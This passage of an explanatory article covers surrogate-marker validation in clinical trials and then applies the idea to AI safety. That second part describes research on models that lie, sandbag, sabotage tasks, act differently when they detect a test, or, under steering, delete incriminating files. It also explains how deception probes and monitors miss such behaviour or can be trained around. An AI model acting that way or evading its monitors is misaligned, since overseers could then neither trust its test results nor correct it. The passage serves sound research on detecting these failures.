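| With the marker | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Without the marker | 20 of 60 (33%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| Everyone | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

In both arms, people with the marker do far better than people without it. The correlation between marker and outcome is 0.67 in each arm, stronger than most of the correlations between retinal thickness and acuity. Investigators who measured only the marker would have called the treatment a success.

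The first three of Prentice's criteria hold here, but the fourth fails because the rate of good outcomes is 33 percentage points lower among treated patients than among untreated patients with the same marker status. Among people with the marker, 67% of treated patients do well, compared with 100% of untreated patients. Among people without it, the figures are 0% and 33%.

The marker is a worse sign in treated patients because two-thirds of those who have it got it from the drug, and the marker did them no good. But the marker does help the 20 people in the middle group, who do well with it and badly without it. So even proof that a marker causes good outcomes on average doesn't rule out the paradox, as *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out.

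*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together do rule it out:

- In each arm, patients with more of the marker do at least as well as those with less.
- The treatment shifts the marker upward, or at least not downward, across its whole range.
- At every marker level, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

The 100 people meet the first two conditions and fail the last. That condition is weaker than Prentice's fourth criterion, because it allows the treatment to have benefits that bypass the marker. But a new trial that measures only the marker can't check it. Researchers have to assume it holds because it held for earlier treatments. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes recent attempts to work out how wrong such assumptions can be before the paradox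 appears.

Another approach, principal stratification, sorts people into groups like those in the first table, by what each person's marker would do with and without treatment. The SPIRIT-Surrogate checklist gives two requirements for this approach. Treatment must change the outcome only in people whose marker it also changes, and the marker must predict the outcome well. The 100 people meet the first requirement too, but they fail the second.

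### The proportion of the effect explained

Prentice's fourth criterion gives a yes-or-no answer. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed measuring how much of a treatment's effect the marker accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect on the outcome after adjusting for the marker / unadjusted effect)

If adjusting for the marker removes the whole effect, the proportion is 1. If adjustment makes no difference, it is 0.

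They tried it on a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 middle-aged men. Over an average of 7.4 years, 8.8% of the men on placebo and 6.9% of those on the drug had a heart attack or died of coronary disease. The drug's effect, on a logarithmic scale, was −0.261. After adjustment for cholesterol at one year it was −0.131:

1 − (−0.131 / −0.261) ≈ 0.50

Cholesterol seemed to explain half of the benefit, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7% to 591%, which Freedman and colleagues called too wide to be useful.

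The interval was so wide because the drug's effect was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues also considered an effect of four standard errors, which few trials find, and assumed that the marker truly explained all of it. They calculated that researchers would then have up to a 92% chance of showing that the marker explained more than half of the effect, but only about a 25% chance of showing that it explained more than three-quarters.

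The quantity also isn't really a proportion. For the 100 people, the unadjusted effect is −0.20 and the adjusted effect is −0.33, so:

1 − (−0.33 / −0.20) ≈ −0.67

In two trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, the proportion of the treatment's effect on survival explained by time to progression was 1.34. The proportion exceeded 1 because adjusting for time to progression changed the estimated effect from a small benefit to a small harm.

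Buyse and Molenberghs showed why such values arise. For continuous measurements on a standardized scale:

proportion explained = ρ × (effect on the marker / effect on the outcome)

Here ρ is the correlation between marker and outcome within the treatment groups. It can't exceed 1, but the ratio it multiplies can be any size. With a correlation of 0.8 and an effect on the marker twice as large as the effect on the outcome, the "proportion" is 1.6. The "proportion" is negative if the correlation is positive but the two effects go in opposite directions.

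Buyse and Molenberghs therefore recommended reporting the two parts separately. The adjusted association measures how closely the marker and the outcome are associated within the treatment groups. The relative effect is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the marker. Researchers could use the relative effect to predict how a new drug will affect the outcome. With a relative effect of 0.5, a drug that improves the marker by ten units should improve the outcome by five.

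In the interferon trial, the relative effect was 0.94, suggesting that the treatment's effect on sight at six months carried over almost fully to one year. But the confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. With ten times as many patients and the same results, the interval would have narrowed to 0.73–1.20. Even then, the prediction would rest on the assumption that doubling the effect on the marker always doubles the effect on the outcome, which can't be tested with the single data point that one trial provides.

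### Comparing effects across trials

Checking whether larger effects on a marker go with larger effects on the outcome requires several trials. The method that Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, introduced has two steps. Researchers first estimate two effects in each trial i, an effect αᵢ on the marker and an effect βᵢ on the outcome. Then they fit a line through the pairs:

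βᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁αᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in the βᵢ that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means the effect on the marker predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help at all. The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between marker and outcome across patients, after accounting for the trial and the treatment. Only the trial-level R² measures how well the marker can stand in for the outcome when judging a treatment. Macular volume had a low trial-level R² of about 0.10, based on a correlation of 0.32 between treatment effects on volume and acuity.

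Buyse and colleagues tested the method on four ovarian cancer trials with 1,194 patients. Four trials are too few to fit a line, so they split the two larger ones by treatment center, which gave them 50 units. The R² between time to progression and survival was 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the individual level. They concluded that time to progression could serve as a surrogate for survival, although it would save little time because most patients died within a year of progression. The measure of progression also included deaths from the disease, so it partly agreed with survival by definition.

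The validation results were worse in the interferon trial, even though the marker and the outcome were the same eye test, taken six months apart. With the 36 centers as the units of analysis, the trial-level R² was 0.69 and the individual-level R² was 0.48. Buyse and colleagues judged both too low for visual acuity at six months to be a reliable surrogate for acuity at one year.

In both analyses, some centers had only two patients, so luck strongly affected their estimated effects. If one treated patient happens to do well, both the marker and the outcome look better at that center. A trial-level R² from small centers may therefore partly reflect the association between marker and outcome in individual patients, which the method is meant to separate out.

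Using whole trials avoids much of this problem, but there are rarely enough of them. Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, warn that a line through five schizophrenia trials could give an overly optimistic R². Chance alone produces some fit. If the effects in n trials are completely unrelated, the average R² is still about:

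1 / (n − 1)

That is 0.25 for five trials. The more elaborate models can also fail. For the interferon data, one version produced a trial-level R² of 0.9999, which Molenberghs and colleagues dismissed as untrustworthy after checking the calculation.

It is also hard to say how high R² should be. Molenberghs and colleagues don't propose a fixed cut-off, because clinical judgment has to play a part. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, suggested a measure in units that doctors already use. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the marker that predicts an effect on the outcome greater than zero. In practice, it is the point at which the lower end of the prediction interval reaches zero:

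λ₀ + λ₁ × threshold − 1.96 × prediction error = 0

Suppose that, across many trials, each additional micron of retinal thinning went with 0.05 more letters on the eye chart. Suppose also that λ₀ is zero and that the line's predictions have a standard error of two letters. (These numbers are invented.) Then:

threshold = 1.96 × 2 / 0.05 ≈ 78 microns

A drug that thinned the retina by 60 microns more than its competitor would have a predicted advantage of three letters, but the interval would run from about one letter worse to seven letters better. A trial measuring only thickness would need to find a difference of at least 78 microns before researchers could be reasonably confident of a benefit. If no known drug achieves such a difference, the marker is useless as a surrogate, however high its R².

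Passing the threshold predicts only some benefit, which may be too small to matter to patients. The prediction is also reliable only if the new trial resembles the earlier ones, so it may be wrong for a drug that affects patients in a new way.

### Fleming and DeMets's diagrams

The statistical methods can show that a marker has failed, but not why. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, drew the possible explanations as causal diagrams. In the ideal case, the disease and the treatment both affect the outcome only through the marker. They described four ways that real cases can differ from this.

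| Causal structure | Error in a trial that measures only the marker | Possible example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The disease causes the marker and the outcome by separate routes | Finds a benefit where there is none | Aspirin and microaneurysms |
| The disease harms patients by several routes, and the treatment blocks only the one through the marker | Overstates the benefit | VEGF blockers and retinal thickness |
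| The treatment blocks a route that bypasses the marker | Misses a benefit | Ruboxistaurin and the severity scale |
| The treatment also affects patients in ways unrelated to the disease process | Misses a harm, or an additional benefit | Encainide, flecainide and extra heartbeats |

Researchers can use the diagrams before a trial starts to decide what to look for. But the diagrams depend on knowing the biology, so they leave out any route that nobody has discovered. Even the ideal diagram, in which the treatment's whole effect on the outcome goes through the marker, doesn't guarantee safety. The treatment in the example of the 100 people fit that diagram and still did harm.

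The best-known example of a harm that a surrogate endpoint missed comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), in which drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats increased deaths among people who had had a heart attack. The FDA had approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for their effect on heart rhythm.

CAST's investigators first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, and only then randomly assigned the patient to a drug or a placebo. The marker therefore responded in everyone who entered the comparison. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

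| | Drug | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

The death rate was about 2.4 times as high on the drugs as on placebo, with one additional death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators couldn't explain how the drugs had caused the additional deaths.

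Only a trial that counted deaths could reveal the danger, which a longer or more careful study of extra heartbeats would have missed. This trial needed about 1,500 people and less than a year.

### Early worsening under tight glucose control

A marker can also mislead when researchers measure it too soon. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) compared intensive insulin treatment, which aimed to bring blood sugar close to normal, with conventional treatment in people with type 1 diabetes. Researchers photographed each patient's retina every six months.

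In the first year, intensive treatment seemed to harm the eyes. *Early Worsening of Diabetic Retinopathy in the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial* reports that retinopathy worsened in 13.1% of 711 patients on intensive treatment and 7.6% of 728 on conventional treatment. Patients counted as worse if they moved up at least three steps on the ETDRS scale, or developed certain new lesions or clinically important retinopathy. If the trial had ended at 12 months, researchers would have concluded that intensive treatment raised the rate of worsening by about 70%.

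By 18 months, about half of the patients in each group who had worsened early had recovered. Intensive treatment began to show a benefit after about three years, and over the whole trial it reduced the risk of retinopathy developing or progressing by 34% to 76%, depending on the measure. Intensively treated patients who had worsened early ended up doing about as well as, or better than, conventionally treated patients who hadn't.

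Among the patients whose retinopathy worsened early, two developed high-risk proliferative retinopathy and three developed clinically significant macular edema. All five responded well to treatment, and no case led to serious loss of sight. The DCCT researchers recommended eye checks every three months during the first 6 to 12 months for people with long-standing poor control, especially if they already had moderate retinopathy.

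The FDA treats hemoglobin A1c as a validated surrogate for small-vessel complications, but a larger drop in A1c during the first six months was one of the main risk factors for early worsening of retinopathy. For about a year, patients whose A1c fell most were more likely to have their retinopathy worsen, although lower blood sugar protected the retina over several years. Validating A1c therefore requires stating the period over which it is supposed to predict benefit.

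Prentice saw a similar problem in a large heart-disease trial in which one group substantially reduced its blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected drop in coronary deaths. He suggested that the full benefit of lowering a risk factor may take a long time to appear, and that lowering it may never make up for earlier damage. This was one reason he was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates.

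### Why validation holds for a context of use

Under Prentice's definition, a marker is a surrogate for an outcome only with respect to a particular set of treatments. He gave the example of blood pressure, which might stand in for heart disease in a trial of drugs that lower it but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, how much people smoke could be a good surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking classes, but it would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in people who keep smoking.

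A marker can meet the fourth criterion for one drug and fail it for another. Freedman and colleagues thought that a marker validated for one treatment could be used for others that affect the disease through the same pathway. That is reasonable, but someone has to show that the pathway is the same, and a drug can also have unexpected effects, as encainide and flecainide did.

A surrogate's validity also depends on the patients and the care they receive, as the rescue injections in the aflibercept trial showed. A trial-level R² from old trials reflects the care patients received at the time.

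A surrogate's context also includes the decision it is used to make. Molenberghs and colleagues are most wary of surrogates in phase 3 trials, because once one such trial adopts a surrogate, later trials are likely to use it too. Researchers then stop collecting the data that would show whether the relationship between the surrogate and the true endpoint had changed.

An international guideline on trial statistics calls for evidence of all three claims, about mechanism, prediction and intervention. It lists them as considerations to weigh, so a strong biological case might partly make up for having few trials.

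### Using a surrogate before validation

For a slow disease, strict validation may be impossible in practice. Retinopathy can take 10 or 20 years to cause blindness. Researchers would need several trials of that length, with different treatments, before they could reliably relate effects on the surrogate to effects on blindness. By then, doctors would be using newer drugs, so the result might no longer apply, and people who might have kept their sight would have gone blind.

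An unvalidated surrogate may also be justified when a disease kills quickly and has no good treatment. Molenberghs and colleagues describe how the AIDS epidemic, encouraging early results with the drug zidovudine, and pressure for faster testing led researchers to replace survival with counts of CD4 immune cells, and later with the amount of virus in the blood. They did so despite serious concerns about both markers. Buyse and Molenberghs report that CD4 counts proved useful for monitoring patients but had limited value as a surrogate.

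A simple calculation shows when the gamble can make sense. Suppose a drug improves an unvalidated marker. If the marker is a good guide, the drug will prevent b cases of blindness per 1,000 people. Whether or not it is, the drug will cause h cases of comparable harm. With probability p that the marker is a good guide, treatment is worthwhile on average if:

p × b > h, or p > h / b

When a tablet would prevent ten cases if it works and causes two either way, a 20% chance that it works is enough to justify using it, or 10% if it causes only one. So it can be rational to use a cheap, safe tablet on fairly weak evidence.

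The weak point of the calculation is the estimate of h, because safety data from a short trial can miss rare or delayed harms. The drugs in CAST did most of their damage through the kind of event that doctors expected them to prevent. If nobody knows the size of h, the calculation is unreliable even when b is high. The argument is therefore strongest for drugs with a long safety record in other diseases, such as fenofibrate, and weakest for new drugs that healthy people would take for decades.

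Researchers also have a less noble reason to use surrogates, which is to save resources. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming note in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that trials measuring how patients feel, function or survive take substantial resources, which gives researchers a powerful incentive to look for smaller, shorter and cheaper designs. That incentive exists for fast diseases as well as slow ones, and CAST shows that an outcome trial is sometimes feasible.

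### How often approved surrogates have trial-level support

American law requires the FDA to publish a list of the surrogate endpoints on which it has based drug approvals. This list, the *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, covers both accelerated and traditional approval, and the agency offers it as a guide for companies planning trials.

In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), Joshua Wallach and colleagues examined 37 of the listed markers, which cover 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. They searched for published meta-analyses of trials that compared treatment effects on the marker with treatment effects on any clinical outcome. According to Emory University, where Wallach works, they found none for 22 of the markers (59%).

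A marker without a meta-analysis isn't necessarily a bad one. Some diseases may have too few trials to combine, the FDA may have seen unpublished data, and a marker in the direct path of a disease may need less support. Even when there is a meta-analysis, it may have found only a weak association. But the finding conflicts with what officials had said about their own practice. *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, reports them as saying that traditional approvals based on surrogates usually rested, at a minimum, on such meta-analyses. The memo recommends that the FDA state the strength of the evidence for each marker in the table, because companies treat any listed marker as accepted.

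Accelerated approval requires later confirmatory trials, which are meant to make up for the weaker initial evidence. Ian Liu and colleagues studied 50 products other than cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024, according to RAPS, an organization for regulatory professionals. Most of the pivotal trials used surrogate measures as their primary endpoints, as the program is designed to allow. But many of the confirmatory trials also relied on surrogates, AJMC reports. A drug can then move from provisional to full approval without any trial measuring whether patients live longer or feel better.

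## Signals inside a model: probes for deception and test awareness

A microaneurysm shows that diabetes is damaging a capillary, often years before the patient notices anything. AI researchers similarly look in a language model's internal computation for signs that it is deceiving someone or has recognized a test, even when its answers look normal. Of the measurements used in AI safety, these signals come closest to a marker of mechanism. Such a signal could correctly show what is happening inside a model and still poorly predict what the model will do in real use.

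### How a probe works

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that works on these numbers instead of the text. To train one, researchers collect honest and deceptive replies, record the activations at a chosen layer, and find the weights that best separate the two groups:

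score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. A higher score means the activations look more like those in the deceptive examples. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along it the model's current activations lie.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published a widely cited deception probe. They trained it on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tried it on new scenarios. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, which company policy forbids it to use. If the model trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie. Another scenario tested for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability.

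*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 for the probe. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A probe with a very high AUROC can still miss most lies, because the share it catches depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%.

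An agent may also take many turns to finish a task. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in an honest run of 20 turns would be:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

So even at the looser threshold, which missed over 40% of the falsified runs, a third of honest runs of that length would set off an alarm.

*AgentDecept* also took its activations from one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts Gemini had produced. The probe therefore detected how GLM-4.7-Flash represents deceptive text and couldn't detect anything inside Gemini. That signal may help an auditor, but it isn't a marker of the mechanism behind the deception.

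### The shortage of reliable labels

Deception has no equivalent of the letter chart, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. To test a detector for this, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field doesn't have enough such examples.

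A model can make a false statement without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model has probably learned a reflex, not a strategy for making Alice believe something. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to vary the situation and see whether the model's behavior depends on what the other person seems to believe.

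Roleplay is another cause. MASK, a benchmark meant to measure honesty, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents at a facility that has been breached. The President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its "ramrod straight" posture and calm expression, then assured the President that the documents were safe. Under MASK's scoring, this would count as dishonest, but it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model what job the author of such a prompt most likely had, "AI safety researcher" was an extremely common answer.

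They raise the same objection to the insider-trading scenario Apollo used. The prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot called Alpha, so a probe might do well just by detecting that the model is playing a role.

A prompt can also change what a model "believes", meaning the belief that best predicts its behavior. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If the prompt did change Gemini's belief about its identity, then Gemini wasn't lying when it called itself Qwen. In the MASK scenarios, however, Gemini almost always dropped its character when told that it could stop roleplaying. The label "contradicts what the model said elsewhere" therefore covers quite different cases.

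One way around the problem is to label a reply as deceptive only if the model's written reasoning contains an explicit intention to deceive. These labels are usually clear, but every deceptive example then contains talk of deception. A probe that detects only such talk would score very well and might miss any deception the model doesn't put into words. Another approach is to train a false belief into a model so that researchers know what it believes. But to check that the training worked, they would still have to work out what the model believes, which is the original problem.

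Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether probes detect strategic deception, though they don't predict that probes will fail. A high AUROC shows that a probe can reproduce its labels. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), which reuses four of Apollo's datasets, those labels came from another language model, GPT-4o. The researchers also left out replies that GPT-4o marked as ambiguous. That is a sensible way to get clean training data, but it makes the test easier than real monitoring, where a probe has to score ambiguous replies too.

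### Probes since 2025

The strongest newer results come from detecting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on nine models, with up to 152,980 training examples. In one experiment, the researchers elicited a model's belief, pressured it to say something else, and tested whether a probe could detect if the pressured answer matched the belief. They withheld the model's written reasoning so the probe couldn't rely on a stated plan to lie. They also tested models developed in China, which often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions. In one comparison of probe designs, a set of linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89, and a more elaborate type reached 0.98.

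The same researchers used SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent has instructions to do an ordinary job and, without arousing suspicion, a harmful side job. On two of the three largest models, the probes separated sabotage from honest work better than the other monitors did.

*Telling FIBS* partly answers the labeling objection. In SHADE-Arena, the researchers know which agents are sabotaging the job because they assigned the sabotage. But an agent that sabotages on instruction may differ internally from one that came up with the plan itself. And the experiment on pressured answers depends on the model still holding its original belief under pressure, which the Qwen example puts in doubt.

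There is also some evidence that deception looks similar inside different models. Models have different internal dimensions, so a probe trained on one can't normally be applied to another. *Rift* (2026) got around this with 48 neutral prompts, which every model processed. The researchers replaced each activation h with its similarities to the activations that the neutral prompts had produced in the same model:

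rᵢ = cos(h, aᵢ), for i = 1 to 48

Every model's state then becomes a list of 48 comparable numbers. A detector built on Qwen could detect deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and the pattern also held across prompt formats and languages. A quirk of one dataset would be unlikely to transfer so widely. But the prompts asked for deception, for example in a roleplay, so the models may share a representation of pretending on request, rather than of the kind of deception that worries Smith and colleagues.

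Probes did much worse in other tests. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that probes built with Apollo's default prompts performed poorly across varied deception datasets, including MASK, and that probes pick up accidental features of their training data. The paper recommends building probes for particular types of deception.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a test in which the AUROC fell to 0.374, worse than guessing, and its own experiments suggest how this can happen. If a probe's training examples all come from situations where the model cooperates, the true answer is always the answer the model is about to give, so a probe meant to detect truth may learn to detect the planned answer instead. When the model lies, such a probe labels the false answer as true. At the final layer, probes trained this way had an AUROC near zero. Probes trained on a mixture of cooperative and deceptive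 situations reached 1.000. The information was still there, but its apparent meaning had flipped, much as high microaneurysm turnover is a bad sign in an untreated eye but can be a good one after an injection.

All of this evidence concerns the claim about mechanism, which it supports fairly well for deception on request but leaves open for strategic deception. Most of these probes classify the reply a model is giving at that moment, so their AUROC is closer to the accuracy of a diagnosis than to that of a forecast. To support the claim that a probe is a prognostic marker, researchers would have to find that models with higher probe scores in testing later deceive people more often.

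### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts that resemble ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

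This has already affected how evaluators report their results. Fortune (2025) reports that when Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to evaluation awareness. Later, an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

A model might recognize a test without mentioning it, so evaluators who discard every trial in which the model mentions a test might still analyze some in which it recognized one. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a search for this unspoken awareness. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many recurring patterns, called features. They compared an early version of the model with the final one to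 see which features had become more active during training.

On tests of misbehavior, several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten that increased most. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, before the model wrote anything, so the model's remarks about being tested couldn't have caused the increase there.

### Steering as a causal test

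A feature that becomes active during tests might have no influence on behavior. To find out, researchers can change it and see what happens, a method called steering. While the model is running, they add a direction v to its activations h, as *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) sets out:

h̃ = h + λv

A positive λ strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative λ suppresses it. If the magnitude of λ is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense.

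The direction can come from a sparse autoencoder or from a pair of contrasting prompts. For example, Anthropic recorded activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and for "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted the second set from the first. Suppressing this direction should make the model treat its situation as more real.

Anthropic did this with 14 directions, ten from the autoencoder and four from pairs of prompts. The main test used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something harmful or unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. Anthropic calls such actions "misaligned".

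| Test | Mentioned being tested, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, awareness suppressed | Misaligned, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | — |

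In the invented scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. For most directions, this led to misaligned actions in at most five of the 100 scenarios, and for some it led to none. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features with the same strength. The model's mentions of testing fell by less and it took no misaligned actions, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

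One of the changed scenarios shows why unspoken awareness matters. Without steering, Claude refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the difference between "undergoing testing" and "having a conversation", it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Unusually, it didn't discuss the decision, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have made the model reason less well.

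The researchers also tested whether the features predicted behavior without steering. They sampled ten responses to each of the 100 prompts from an earlier version of the model, because the final version had too few trials in which it didn't mention a test. In trials without a mention, the activity of four features predicted misaligned responses better than chance, but only weakly. The result held when the researchers used activations from the prompt alone, so some prediction was possible before the model began to respond.

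Anthropic has some evidence for each of the three claims about these features. The features became more active on artificial scenarios during training, they weakly predicted misbehavior, and suppressing some of them made misbehavior more common. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains part of the model's good behavior in tests but not all of it, since even the worst result was better than Claude Sonnet 4's. It found no sign that the model was trying to fool anyone, and suggested that recognizing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

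These experiments still measured behavior in invented scenarios, so the 8–9% rate under steering doesn't estimate how often Claude would misbehave in real use. The scenarios were designed to elicit misbehavior, and steering puts the model into a state that may never occur naturally.

### What else steering might change

A drug can affect patients by a route that bypasses the marker, and steering can likewise change a model's behavior without acting through test awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) explains that a direction for test awareness may overlap with directions that control safe behavior. Suppressing it would then make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. Other researchers have found that steering for quite different properties made it easier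 or harder to get a model to break its rules, because the directions for those properties overlapped with one for refusal.

A small overlap could be enough. Suppose the cosine between the awareness direction and the refusal direction is 0.3 (an invented figure). Then subtracting ten units along the first also moves the model three units away from refusal:

10 × 0.3 = 3

Anthropic considered this explanation and thought it unlikely, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behavior and the features don't seem to represent ethics. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since two directions can overlap even if neither prompt mentions both ideas. The random features don't rule the explanation out either, because a random direction will usually overlap little with refusal. To fully support the causal claim, researchers would need to meet something like Prentice's fourth criterion,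 which here would mean showing that steering affects behavior only through awareness.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* gives another reason not to assume that a direction's label is accurate. In the open model GPT-OSS-20b, steering with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to please or flatter, raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. Researchers who tested only the scheming features might have concluded that evaluation awareness is linked specifically to scheming.

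The best evidence that steering can work as intended comes from a "model organism", a model that researchers train to have a behavior they want to study. Hua and colleagues used steering to suppress the distinction between testing and real use in such a model. It then behaved during a test more as it did in deployment, even though the prompt still contained a clue that this was a test. Researchers can know how a model organism behaves in deployment and compare the steered model with that, but they have no such comparison for a commercial model that hasn't been released.

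### Newer Claude models

In February 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which again used features and related tools to study the model's behavior. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main result, that suppressing evaluation awareness led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior" and had limited effects on other tests. The increases were mainly in going along with harmful instructions and misuse.

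This has a less worrying interpretation. Checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects suspicious requests, in which case it would do the same check in real use and be just as careful. The steering also seems to have reduced spoken awareness without much effect on unspoken awareness. If so, we can learn little about the effect of unspoken awareness from the small change in behavior, just as we can learn little about microaneurysms from the ponalrestat trials, because the drug may never have changed their number.

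By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use. References to being tested were also significantly more common in Sonnet 5's outputs than in those of earlier models, but Anthropic had seen "only modest behavioral effects".

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a different measure. An investigator with access to the model's internals examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a definite choice the model made. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the results:

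| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The post criticizes the system card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behavior, which seems fair. If awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, the audit might greatly overstate the model's safety. Or most of those choices might have been harmless, or the same ones the model would have made anyway. The score shows that the signal is common, but readers need to know the size of its effect to judge how far to discount the audit.

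### Are internal signals harder to fake?

The main argument for internal signals is that a model can control its words more easily than its activations. A person with diabetes can eat carefully on the day of a blood sugar test, but this has little effect on hemoglobin A1c, which reflects months of blood sugar. If activations are similarly hard to manipulate, probes could catch deception that a reader of the model's answers would miss.

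The argument for checking a model's internals has become stronger as models have gained more control over what they write. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, reading its reasoning would be less reliable, and checking its internals would be more valuable.

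But the advantage depends on deception having a consistent internal sign, which Smith and colleagues regard as an open question. They give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent can notice and exploit this pattern, but the program may have no internal representation of a discovered attack because it finds each move through a separate search. Some forms of deception might likewise be a pattern in a model's behavior with no single internal cause for a probe to detect.

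The advantage may also disappear if developers train a model to lower its probe score. Training favors any change that lowers the score. The model might become more honest, or it might keep deceiving people while its activations change in ways the probe doesn't measure. In experiments with this kind of training, some monitors have been highly vulnerable and others have kept working.

A probe can become less accurate as a model is trained, even if the training never uses the probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues on four models that went through reinforcement learning, without the probe, on tasks with checkable answers. The average AUROC outside the probe's original domain fell to 0.376, with wide variation between models (standard deviation 0.261). A probe that works on one version of a model therefore needs testing again after further training, and each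 new test needs reliably labeled examples of deception.

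## Biology knowledge tests and a laboratory trial with novices

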